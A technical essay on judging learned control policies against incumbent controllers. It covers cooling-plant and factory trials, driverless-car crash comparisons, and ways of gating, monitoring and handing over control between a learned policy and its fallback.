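Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a new version that controlled the cooling directly. Its improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The developers had deliberately restricted this version to a narrower range of settings and measured it against the site's past performance, so the 30% is not a decline from the earlier 40%. Comparing a site with its past is weaker evidence than switching the system on and off, because repairs or a mild winter can also make the site look better.

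Two of the departures surprised the operators or taught them something. The 2016 system spread the cooling load across more equipment instead of less, and the 2018 system made colder water than usual in winter. An alarm based on disagreement would have flagged both. Running more fans can save energy because the power a fan needs grows roughly with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power.

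The same departure can be wrong for other equipment. In a building Google's researchers studied later, two chillers used more energy than one when the building needed about 700 kilowatts of cooling, but less when it needed 2,800. An engineer therefore has to know which machine it is and its load to judge whether the policy was right to start a second one.

### Two chiller plants on alternate days

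That building was one of the sites in a much better documented pair of trials. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned policy at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, which cools water for the buildings and releases the heat outdoors, typically through cooling towers. The incumbent was a set of rules from Trane, a supplier of building controls, that set which machines ran and their target temperatures and flows.

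Every five minutes, the learned policy evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded those predicted to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. About one decision in twenty, or 14 a day, was a deliberate experiment, so part of the policy's disagreement with the rules was by design.

The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned policy used 9% less energy than the incumbent rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the agreed limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so the savings would probably have been larger against an untuned incumbent.

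The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the machines ran near their capacity, which left the policy fewer choices. The trials mostly took place between the hot and cold seasons, so savings over a full year could differ.

One of the main departures was again colder water, this time in the loop between the chillers and the cooling towers. Cooling this water further makes the towers use more power and the chillers use less. Suppose the towers go from 40 to 55 kilowatts and the chillers from 400 to 365. Total power falls by 20 kilowatts, or 4.5%, but an alarm that monitored only the towers would register a 38% increase. The incumbent had kept this temperature setting constant, so nearly any sensible adjustment would have counted as disagreement.

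In another departure, the policy appeared to break the 45 °F (about 7 °C) limit on water leaving the plant by sometimes setting a chiller to 47 °F. The limit applied to the main sensor's reading, and the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher. A setting of 45 °F therefore produced water at 43 °F, colder than necessary, while 47 °F produced exactly 45 °F. The policy had learned this offset from the data. An engineer who saw only the two proposed settings would reasonably have preferred the one from the rules.

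Luo and colleagues also routinely compared the two controllers' decisions during the project, the closest any of these trials came to a working disagreement check. Several times, they found that the rule-based controller had taken an action the policy would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. These disagreements arose because the engineers had set the policy's limits too tightly, and they worked with Trane to relax them.

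*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Later cooling trials and a chemical plant

Newer results are consistent with this, though published accounts often describe the comparison in less detail. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 trial by Zhan and colleagues in which a policy trained on recorded data saved 14 to 21% of energy in a working data centre. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that field evidence has not kept up with the algorithms, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

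Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a policy that Silvestri and colleagues tested for a building that stored heat and cold in its concrete structure. In simulation, the policy used 29% more energy than an ideal planner that controlled temperature equally well. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The ideal planner set a much higher standard than the rules that actually ran the building, so a team that rejected the policy because of the 29% would have kept a worse controller.

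The ENEOS Materials distillation column remains the main example from chemical plants. The trial did not alternate between the policy and the incumbent, as the chiller plant trials did, so it is hard to tell how much of the reported 40% saving in steam came from the policy and how much from changes in feed, product or weather. An alarm on differences in valve position would probably have fired often. During the six-month review, the operators' acceptances were more informative than the size of these differences, because someone who knew the column had looked at each recommendation.

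### When the incumbent does better

The clearest loss for a learned policy was in the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied. The policy, which left one of two generators idle, had cut costs by 18% in simulation, but in the real factory it cost nearly 4% more than the rule-based incumbent.

An alarm based on disagreement with the incumbent would have gone off in both the simulation and the factory, for the same reason. The engineers had seen the disagreement, but they had a good argument from the simulation for ignoring it. The trial lasted only three days, and the cost difference of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour could partly reflect changes in demand. But the learned policy also delivered cooler water, so it had no obvious advantage to offset the slightly higher cost.

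*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result from an occupied house in Indiana. A learned policy set the heat pump's thermostat for one month, and a planner that engineers had tuned by hand set it for another. Compared with the incumbent, a thermostat at a constant setting, the policy saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy and the planner saved 18.1%, after correcting for the weather. The 95% interval for the policy runs from 2.6% to 38.3%, which is too wide to tell which of the two saved more.

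The policy also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once soon after the start and twice midway through the month. The planner kept them acceptably comfortable. Part of the policy's saving may have come from keeping the house cooler, which any controller could do. If it is 0 °C outside, a house at 20 °C loses about 5% less heat than one at 21 °C.

When the incumbent holds a constant setpoint, disagreement only measures how far the policy moves the thermostat, so an alarm would have fired for both controllers. The direction of the disagreement was more useful, because a policy that repeatedly sets a lower temperature than the occupants chose will probably make them cold. Shadow mode could have shown this on the first day, but not how the policy would behave as the house cooled and the policy adapted to the results.

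Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use a different learning method, but it proved unworkable in practice. They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms. Running a controller in shadow mode on the real equipment can expose some of these errors before a trial.

### Human drivers as the incumbent

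The largest comparison of a learned policy with its incumbent is in driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Counting "maybe" as yes, about 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes with a driverless Waymo.

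Waymo's 64 crashes over about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Adjusting for the mix of cities hardly changes the reduction, since applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, and 64 is 67% fewer.

Some of the subtotals are very small. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Waymo's cars were in three collisions with cyclists, about as many as expected, but the data are compatible with anything from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The evidence is clearer for rear-end collisions, since Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice and human drivers would have done so about 22 times.

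The comparison has several limits:

- The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them. Both exclude motorways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.
- Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.
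- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a car "safe".
- The data end in 2024, and the result may not apply to other companies or cities.

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The result is for the overall outcome and doesn't directly show which individual departures from human driving helped. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, so there was no human action to compare with the car's. The low number of rear-end collisions suggests that keeping a distance and braking in time helped, but it could also reflect where and when the cars drove.

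Even a perfect record of what human drivers would have done might not settle the question. The difference of 2.78 crashes per million miles is one fewer crash per 360,000 miles or so. If the car and an imaginary human driver disagreed noticeably once a mile, there would be about 360,000 disagreements for each crash avoided, and nearly all of them would have had no effect on whether a crash happened.

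A policy that performs well on average can still depart disastrously from the incumbent. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A human driver who knew someone was under the car would not have moved it. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that year, and the programme later ended. Teoh and colleagues could not compare Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers because the company did not publish the necessary mileage, so its overall record may have been better or worse.

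### How good the incumbents were

A large improvement over the incumbent can mean that the learned policy is very good or that the incumbent was poor. In 2002, Desborough and Miller of Honeywell published grades for about 26,000 control loops in process plants. Roughly a third were acceptable or better, another third were fair or poor, and 36% were not under automatic control. Honeywell sold loop-monitoring services, so it had an interest in finding problems. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that an incumbent works well just because it has been in place for years.

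Loops in manual mode are the hardest part of a disagreement log to interpret. If an operator switched a loop to manual months ago, the recorded valve position is whatever that person last chose. The learned policy may constantly differ from that position without disagreeing with any control strategy. Engineers should log whether each loop is in automatic or manual mode, and analyse the two separately.

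A badly tuned incumbent also makes a learned policy look better than it is. If retuning a loop would save 8% and a learned policy saves 10%, the policy's advantage is only two percentage points. Luo and colleagues handled this well by tuning the rules first. The hand-tuned planner was a more informative baseline than the constant thermostat in Indiana, which was much weaker.

### What separated the good departures from the bad

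The size of the departure did not distinguish the policy that did better than the incumbent from the one that did worse. Both the balloon controller and the factory policy left equipment idle that the incumbent would have used.

| Trial | Main departure | Result | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | Changed height less | More time in range, less power | Simulation predicted an improvement |
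| Chiller plants | Colder water from the towers | 9% and 13% less energy | Tests of the policy's model against plant data |
| Occupied house | Cooler rooms | 20.9% less energy, three complaints | Direction of the thermostat changes |
| Factory heating | One generator idle, heat store always active | Nearly 4% higher cost, cooler supply | Simulation predicted an 18% saving |

Simulation predicted the right direction for the balloons but the wrong one for the factory. Even so, it can show how a policy would produce a saving. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), the learned policy used colder water in a simulated data centre, which reduced the flow and therefore the pumping power, for a total saving of about 4%. Engineers can check each of these steps on the real equipment, rather than only the total.

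Luo and colleagues came closest to making such checks before letting a new version take control. Their early models predicted energy use accurately, but the predictions did not depend on the actions, because the incumbent had nearly always chosen the same ones. Such a model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test but been useless for choosing settings. The team therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on physical knowledge and plant data, such as whether the model predicted that energy use would fall when one of two chillers stopped at low load. The average result on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to release a model, and the team accepted some loss of ordinary accuracy in return.

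The problem in the house and the factory was different. The policy did worse than the incumbent on comfort in the house and on water temperature in the factory. Engineers can look for such losses in a shadow log by asking what each frequent departure would take away, and from whom. A lower thermostat setting would obviously make the occupants less comfortable. In the factory, the effect of a departure depended on how the heat store and generator behaved, which the simulation got wrong.

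An inexpensive check for such cases is for operators to make the departure by hand while the incumbent still runs everything else. At a chiller plant, an operator could lower the tower water temperature by one degree for a few hours, on several days with similar weather, and measure the total power. At the factory, engineers could have turned off one generator for a few hours and checked the supply temperature before giving the policy any control. This works only for departures that engineers can describe in a sentence and reverse quickly. A balloon controller that decides minute by minute when to drift, for 39 days, has to be tested in flight.

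## Handing over control and keeping the incumbent as a monitor

After a successful field trial, engineers still have to decide how quickly to give the learned policy control and what to do with the incumbent. Many keep the incumbent running so that a gate can return control to it. Disagreement between the two is one reason to return control, but often not the best one.

### Advice, narrow limits and full control

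Process engineers had a routine for handing over control before learned policies arrived. Many plants use *model predictive control* (MPC), which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the plant, as the balloon planner did. It usually sends targets to the PI loops below it. Engineers commonly run MPC first without letting it act, and check its predictions against what the plant does. Then they switch it on with tight limits on each target and widen the limits over days or weeks. If the MPC computer fails, the PI loops continue with their last targets or with ones an operator sets.

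Learned controllers have followed a similar path. At the ENEOS plant, operators spent six months entering the recommendations they accepted by hand. Google moved from recommendations in 2016 to direct control in 2018, at first within a narrower range of settings. Operators could switch the cooling back to the ordinary rules at any time. Published accounts describe these stages in more detail than the conditions for moving between them, so the conditions below are reasonable choices rather than an industry standard.

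| Stage | Who sets the valve | Reason to advance | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | An operator, who accepts or rejects each proposal | Operators accept most proposals, and engineers can explain the rest | Proposals that would break a limit |
| Narrow limits | The policy, within a band around the incumbent's output | Better results than the incumbent's under similar conditions | Output stuck at the edge of the band while results get worse |
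| Full control | The policy, within the plant's safety limits, while the incumbent calculates silently | None (last stage) | Missing inputs, a safety limit close by, or worse results than the incumbent's |

In the one-number system from earlier, starting from x = 1, the incumbent has a total cost of 2.89 and the optimal policy 1.62. If a limiter keeps the policy's action within a band of 0.1 around the incumbent's, the optimal policy spends four steps at the edge of the band and then acts freely. Its total cost is 2.00, so it achieves 70% of the possible saving. With the same limiter, the system no longer diverges under the policy that previously made it do so. It settles half a unit from the target, with the policy's action permanently at the edge of the band.

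A *veto* switches to the incumbent whenever the difference exceeds 0.1. The incumbent would then control the first seven steps, and the optimal policy would achieve only 4% of the saving.

With narrow limits, it also takes longer to find out whether the policy is any good. Suppose the two controllers run a cooling plant on alternate days, and the difference in energy use between neighbouring days has a standard deviation of 8%. If the policy saves 3% within its band, the saving takes 29 pairs of days, or about two months, to reach twice its standard error. If a tighter band cuts the saving to 1.5%, reaching that threshold takes seven and a half months.

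### Gates that predict disagreement

A veto needs the incumbent's action at every moment, which no human driver could keep supplying for a car that someone else is steering. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by training a classifier to predict when a policy would differ from its teacher. Their method, SafeDAgger, extends the DAgger training method described earlier:

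1. Record the teacher driving, and train the policy to copy it.
2. Mark a recorded moment as unsafe if the squared difference between the two steering values exceeds 0.0025. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so this is a difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. About 22% of the examples were unsafe.
3. Train a small network to predict these marks from the policy's internal activations.
4. Let the policy drive when the prediction is "safe" and the teacher drive otherwise.
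5. Add the teacher's actions in the unsafe moments to the training data, then retrain both networks.

In a racing simulator, a policy trained only to imitate recordings drove badly by itself. With the gate, it drove perfectly on three test tracks, as measured by laps completed and damage. The teacher was in control 7.1% of the time on empty tracks and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of retraining, the policy drove perfectly without the gate.

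The teacher in this experiment was a program that had the exact position and speed of every car, while the policy had only camera images, so giving control to the teacher was nearly always the right decision. A real incumbent rarely has such an advantage. The gate also ignored braking. Because it uses the policy's own activations, it would probably miss an obstacle that did not affect them.

### Repeated switching

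A single threshold can make control switch back and forth between the policy and the incumbent. With the diverging policy and the veto at 0.1, the incumbent reduces x until the difference is below 0.1, and then the policy increases x again. x then moves between about 0.19 and 0.29, and control switches at nearly every step.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses two thresholds. Control passes to a person when the classifier predicts that the difference between the robot's action and the person's will exceed the first threshold. It returns to the robot only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. While the person is acting, the computer can measure this difference directly instead of predicting it.

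They measure the burden on the person as

burden = L × changes of control + actions the person takes,

where L is the time one change of control takes, counted in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, and two interventions of ten actions cost 4L + 20. For someone who has to walk across a workshop to reach the robot, the second pattern is far cheaper.

On three simulated walking and running bodies, two thresholds reduced the number of changes by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues then tried both gates on a real two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations. Each method had ten attempts:

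| Method | Successes | Changes of control | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 | none | none | 119 |
| One threshold (SafeDAgger) | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| Two thresholds (LazyDAgger) | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

A gap as large as 2 against 8 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. With one threshold, the person often lost control before getting the cloth past a difficult stage. The two-threshold gate needed more human actions, but its total burden was lower if a change of control took more than 0.28 of an action.

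Both of its failures happened because the gate never called the person, even though the robot's action differed greatly from what the person would have done. A second threshold improves the end of an intervention but not the beginning. The robot could also wait with the cloth until help came, which a car in traffic can't do.

Control can change less often even when the policy has not improved. If the veto in the one-number system returns control only when the difference is below 0.05, the diverging policy causes a change every four or five steps instead of nearly every step, but x still never settles. Engineers should therefore track how much of the time the incumbent is in control as well as how often control changes.

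### Adding a measure of doubt

A policy can agree with the incumbent by luck. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, address this by training several copies of the policy and measuring how far their proposals spread. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method that uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, gives the rule. The learned policy acts only if

|b − m| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max,

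where b is the expert's action, m the average of the copies' proposals, σ their standard deviation, and Δ and σ_max the two thresholds.

Suppose the incumbent sets a valve to 40%. If five copies propose 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42%, their average is 40% and their spread is 1.4 points. If they propose 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70%, the average is the same but the spread is 21 points. A plain disagreement gate would treat the two cases alike, although in the second the copies have clearly not learned what to do. Menda and colleagues report that their method made training safer than other versions of DAgger did in simulations of a balancing pendulum and a running body.

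A small spread doesn't guarantee that the copies are right, because they share their training data and can be wrong together. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator, in which a car in front turned suddenly and the expert took over, but the spread gave no warning. At another point, the gate triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy could already handle.

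Their replacement, AIM, learns a score for each state and action. Training pushes the score towards +1 for the policy's action when that action differs too much from the expert's, and towards −1 for the expert's own action. A further step passes high scores back to the states that lead to such differences, so the gate can react before they occur. The gate hands control to the expert when the score is in the top 5% of scores over the policy's own recorded states.

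With 2,000 steps of expert help, policies trained with AIM completed 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for Thrifty-DAgger, another gate based on uncertainty. Without its look-ahead step, AIM's figure fell to 57%.

These percentages measure how well the policy drove alone after training. They show that AIM chose useful moments to learn from, but they don't show that it would prevent crashes as a gate. Cai and colleagues also used trained networks in place of human experts and assumed that the expert is always right. The threshold would need to change before AIM could serve as an alarm, because a rule that flags the top 5% of recorded states will flag about 5% of them however well the policy drives.

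### Why a veto keeps the incumbent's mistakes

The expert in the AIM experiment completed 84% of its drives, and the policy completed 82%. Zhang and Cho acknowledge that the expert's performance also limits SafeDAgger's, and suggest further training by trial and error to get past that limit. The limit defeats the purpose of replacing an incumbent that is not good enough. A gate that forbids every difference always carries out the incumbent's action, so the plant runs exactly as it did before.

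Suppose each state has two possible actions, one of which is right. The incumbent is wrong in 5% of states and the learned policy in 2%, and their errors are independent. They differ in 6.8% of states, and the policy is right in 72% of those. A gate that always uses the incumbent's action when they differ is wrong in 5% of states, compared with 2% for a gate that always uses the policy's.

Siding with the incumbent can still make sense if the policy's mistakes are more dangerous. If each one did ten times as much harm as a mistake by the incumbent, putting the policy in charge would cause almost four times as much harm in the disputed states. But to make this choice, the engineer needs to know how often each controller is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do, which can't be learned from the disagreement alone.

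A third controller could break the tie. If it were wrong in 5% of states, independently of the others, a majority vote would be wrong in only 0.44%. However, the experiments on separately written programs give strong reason not to expect the errors to be independent. Engineers can instead settle a conflict by estimating what each action will lead to, or by checking safety directly.

### Choosing the action with the higher estimated value

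Philipp Gassert and Matthias Althoff take the first approach in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*. Their gate compares two predictions of total future reward:

use the learned action if Q(s, π(s)) > Q(s, b(s)), and the incumbent's otherwise.

The test used a point that moves in a 10-by-10 square. The point starts in the left half and has up to 100 steps to reach a goal in the right half. In 95% of runs, the square contains a wall. The incumbent always steers the point straight toward the goal, which is the best route when nothing is in the way. When the wall blocks that route, the point stays behind it until the steps run out.

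The learned policy has to disagree with the incumbent to solve this task, because getting around the wall requires moving the point in a direction the incumbent would never move it. A veto at that moment would return control to the incumbent and leave the point stuck.

The trained combination used the incumbent for more than 90% of steps and the learned policy mainly behind the wall. Once the point was past the wall, the incumbent could take over again. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the combination succeeded, but a policy trained without the incumbent never learned the task because it almost never reached the goal by chance.

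Gassert and Althoff also tried a version in which the learned policy outputs its own decision to take control. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, it left all control to the incumbent. After they added a penalty for proposing actions far from the incumbent's, it improved and slightly outperformed the gate based on predicted reward. So a mild penalty for disagreement can help during training, even where using disagreement to block the learned policy's actions would be harmful.

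The main danger of a value-based gate is that the learned policy takes control based on its own value estimates. These estimates are random at the start of training, and Gassert and Althoff found that the policy acted more often during this period. This is harmless in a simulated square, but in a factory an untrained policy would be moving the equipment.

Even a trained estimate favours the learner, because the policy picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose 20 actions are all truly worth 10, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will average about 11.9. If the prediction for the incumbent's action has its own random error, the gate will choose the learned action about 95% of the time, even though it is no better. The broken policy in the hotel replay, whose reward estimate was stuck at its limit, is a worse example.

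Engineers can require the learned action's predicted reward to exceed the incumbent's by a margin before handing over control, and can predict reward with a model trained on different data from the policy. They should also compare the predicted reward with the actual reward after each takeover. If the actual reward is regularly lower, the gate has been handing over control too readily.

### Switching on safety limits

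In the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a simple, well-understood controller backs up a more capable one that nobody can fully verify. The gate leaves the capable controller in charge as long as the backup could still recover from the present state, and switches to the backup just before recovery would become impossible. This decision does not depend on whether the two controllers disagree. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new main flight controller and a backup that used control laws from the older 747.

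Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the backup takes half a second to start braking and then slows the car at 5 metres per second squared. The car travels 10 metres before braking starts and another 40 before it stops. If a stopped lorry is 80 metres ahead, the gate lets the learned policy carry on, even if the incumbent would already be slowing gently. The gate switches to the backup at 50 metres plus a margin, even if the learned policy and the incumbent would both have kept going.

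The calculation depends on knowing how quickly the backup can slow the car. On a wet road where the car slows at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 77 metres. The gate also has to detect the lorry. If it relies on the same camera as both controllers and the lorry is missed, all three will fail to respond to it.

Simplex protects against disasters but not against poor performance. The policy in the factory heating trial did worse than the incumbent but probably never came near a dangerous state, so engineers would have had to notice the drop in performance from the plant's results.

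For complicated machines, nobody can write down the recoverable states by hand, so some engineers train a network to identify them. A *barrier certificate* assigns each state a number B, which is at least 1 outside the safe region and does not rise on average while the machine runs. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most B's starting value, so a starting value of 0.05 means a risk of at most 5%.

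A learned certificate may be wrong on the real machine. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test it continuously during operation. A score starts at 1, and at each step the computer multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in B),

where λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If B really doesn't rise on average, this happens in at most 5% of runs, however long they last.

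Suppose λ is 10, B never falls by more than 0.1 in a step, and B is now rising by 0.02 per step. The score then grows by a fifth each step and passes 20 after 17 steps, when B has risen by 0.34. The alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the machine, but it does not mean an accident is about to happen. In a test on a learned robot policy, combining these monitors with a fixed intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

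### Cars with two driving systems

In January 2026, Nvidia described the driver-assistance software in a production car, the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, as a learned system that does the main driving and a conventional system that runs in parallel as a safeguard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that an evaluator lets the learned system drive when it is confident of driving safely and otherwise falls back on the conventional one.

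By this account, the gate responds to confidence and safety, so the two systems can disagree without a change of control. Nvidia did not report in its announcement how often they disagree, how often control changes, or how often a change prevented an accident. Without those figures, the arrangement shows that a company considers a conventional backup worth having, but not how much the backup contributes.

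### Warning time and recovery time

An alarm is useful only if the time left before harm covers the alarm's delay, the change of control and the recovery.

Suppose a car is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, 90 centimetres from the edge of its lane. The alarm takes 0.75 seconds and switching to the backup takes another 0.2. By then the car has moved 47 centimetres. If the backup slows the drift at 1 metre per second squared, the car moves another 13 centimetres and stops drifting 30 centimetres from the edge. At twice the drift speed, it crosses the edge before the backup can act. A distracted driver who needs three seconds to take over would be too late in both cases.

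One remedy is to predict trouble further ahead. Zhang and Cho trained a version of SafeDAgger to predict differences one second in advance and saw a similar trend. *Diffusion-SAFE*, in which a copilot takes over from a human driver, predicts 15 possible versions of what the driver will do over the next three seconds and triggers when more than half of them would leave the safe part of the track. The trigger depends on danger, not on disagreement between driver and copilot. Late alarms on sharp turns still sometimes left too little time, because the copilot planned only a second and a half ahead.

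The way control is transferred also matters. The full method moves gradually from the driver's plan towards the copilot's, and it kept the car safe in 93% of simulated handovers. An immediate switch kept it safe in 89%, and the controls moved about six and a half times as abruptly. However, if the driver's plan is already far off the track, the gradual method's small early corrections may be too weak.

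Averaging the two controllers' actions was the worst option, with 76% success and collisions in 16% of handovers. As in the earlier tyre example, a swerve left and a swerve right average out to driving straight ahead. Limiting the policy to a narrow band around the incumbent's output can fail in the same way. If the incumbent steers 5 degrees right around the tyre and the policy proposes 5 degrees left, a band that allows a difference of 3 degrees makes the car steer only 2 degrees right, and it may hit the tyre. Bands work better for valves, because a position between two acceptable ones is usually acceptable.

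### Monitoring the policy without the incumbent

Some monitors don't use the incumbent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one that compares a robot policy's successive plans. The policy plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap in time. Each time the policy plans, the monitor samples many possible plans, measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlap, and adds the change to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

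The consistency monitor allows for several good options because it compares whole distributions of plans instead of single plans. It also raises few false alarms when the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions, which is valuable for a policy that is supposed to do things the incumbent never did. In a simulated task of closing boxes of unusual sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. Monitors that flagged unfamiliar images raised a false alarm on all of those successes. A version of the consistency monitor flagged 99% of the failures and only 7% of the successes.

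However, a policy can be consistently wrong. In tests where the robot mostly stalled or wandered off smoothly, the consistency monitor caught only 44% of failures. Agia therefore added an AI model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress on its task. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the combination flagged all ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. Warnings came after 9.6 seconds on average, and the AI model took about 14 seconds to answer in the tests Agia timed. That may be fast enough to stop a stalled robot, but not to keep a car on the road in a bend. Agia also points out that the method detects failures as they happen and does not predict them.

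A consistency monitor would complement a comparison with the incumbent. It can catch a policy that switches back and forth between two plans, even when both are close to the incumbent's. The comparison can catch a steady, confident error, provided the incumbent would not have made it too. Each extra monitor adds false alarms, so engineers should set the thresholds jointly.

### When the incumbent goes out of date

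After the handover, the learned policy, rather than the incumbent, determines which states occur, and the incumbent calculates the actions it would take in states it may never have produced. The amount of disagreement can therefore change considerably even if neither controller has changed.

In the one-number system, the optimal policy and the incumbent differ by 0.418|x|. With the incumbent in control, as in shadow mode, the difference averages 0.187 over the first ten steps. With the optimal policy in control, x shrinks much faster and the average falls to 0.068. An engineer who still treated 0.187 as normal would overlook a later rise to twice the new average, because it would still be below 0.187. Engineers therefore need to measure a new normal level in the first weeks after the handover, while they are still watching the plant's results closely.

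The incumbent may also be a poor fallback in these new states. A PI loop tuned for rooms between 21 and 24 °C may respond badly if the learned policy has cooled the building to 19 °C before a hot afternoon. Before relying on the loop as a backup, engineers should start it from states the policy has reached, in a simulator or during a quiet period, and check that it recovers. They should also set the loop's initial output to the valve's actual position, so that the handover doesn't cause a sudden jump.

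The incumbent's software tends to fall out of date once nobody depends on it for control. Someone might replace a sensor and update only the learned policy's inputs, or change a unit from Celsius to Fahrenheit without adjusting the incumbent. The two controllers then disagree more, and engineers may blame the learned policy for a fault in the incumbent. They can catch many of these faults by running both controllers on a fixed set of recorded inputs every night and checking that the outputs haven't changed. This doesn't test the live sensors, so engineers should also check that every input is still arriving and within its usual range.

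People are harder to maintain as a reference. Kelly and colleagues expect poorer answers from anyone who is not in control, and people also lose practice. After the policy has run a distillation column for a year, operators will be less used to running it themselves. They can still judge the policy's proposals, as the ENEOS operators did.

Retraining complicates the comparison further. A classifier like SafeDAgger's learns where one particular policy goes wrong, so it may not fit the next version, which is why Zhang and Cho retrain it in each round. If the policy keeps learning while it runs, its behaviour, the states it visits and the usual level of disagreement all change at once. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service,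 as a reasonable first step towards certification. Freezing the policy between releases also helps with monitoring, because a sudden change in disagreement then points to the plant, the inputs or the incumbent.

Bringing the incumbent back on a schedule helps with several of these problems. If the old controller runs a cooling plant for one day in 30 and the learned policy normally saves 10%, the average saving falls by about a third of a percentage point. Engineers can use that day to check whether the fallback still works and to compare the two controllers' actual results again, and operators get some practice. This is practical only where an ordinary day under the incumbent is safe. For a car, the equivalent would be a test track or a simulator.

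At some point the incumbent may no longer be worth keeping. It is useful as a monitor only if its alarms still reveal real faults, which engineers can check by reviewing a random sample of alarms every few months. If nearly all recent disagreements are improvements by the learned policy or harmless differences, they can stop using the incumbent as an alarm. They may still need it as a backup, or need to build a simpler backup before they switch it off.
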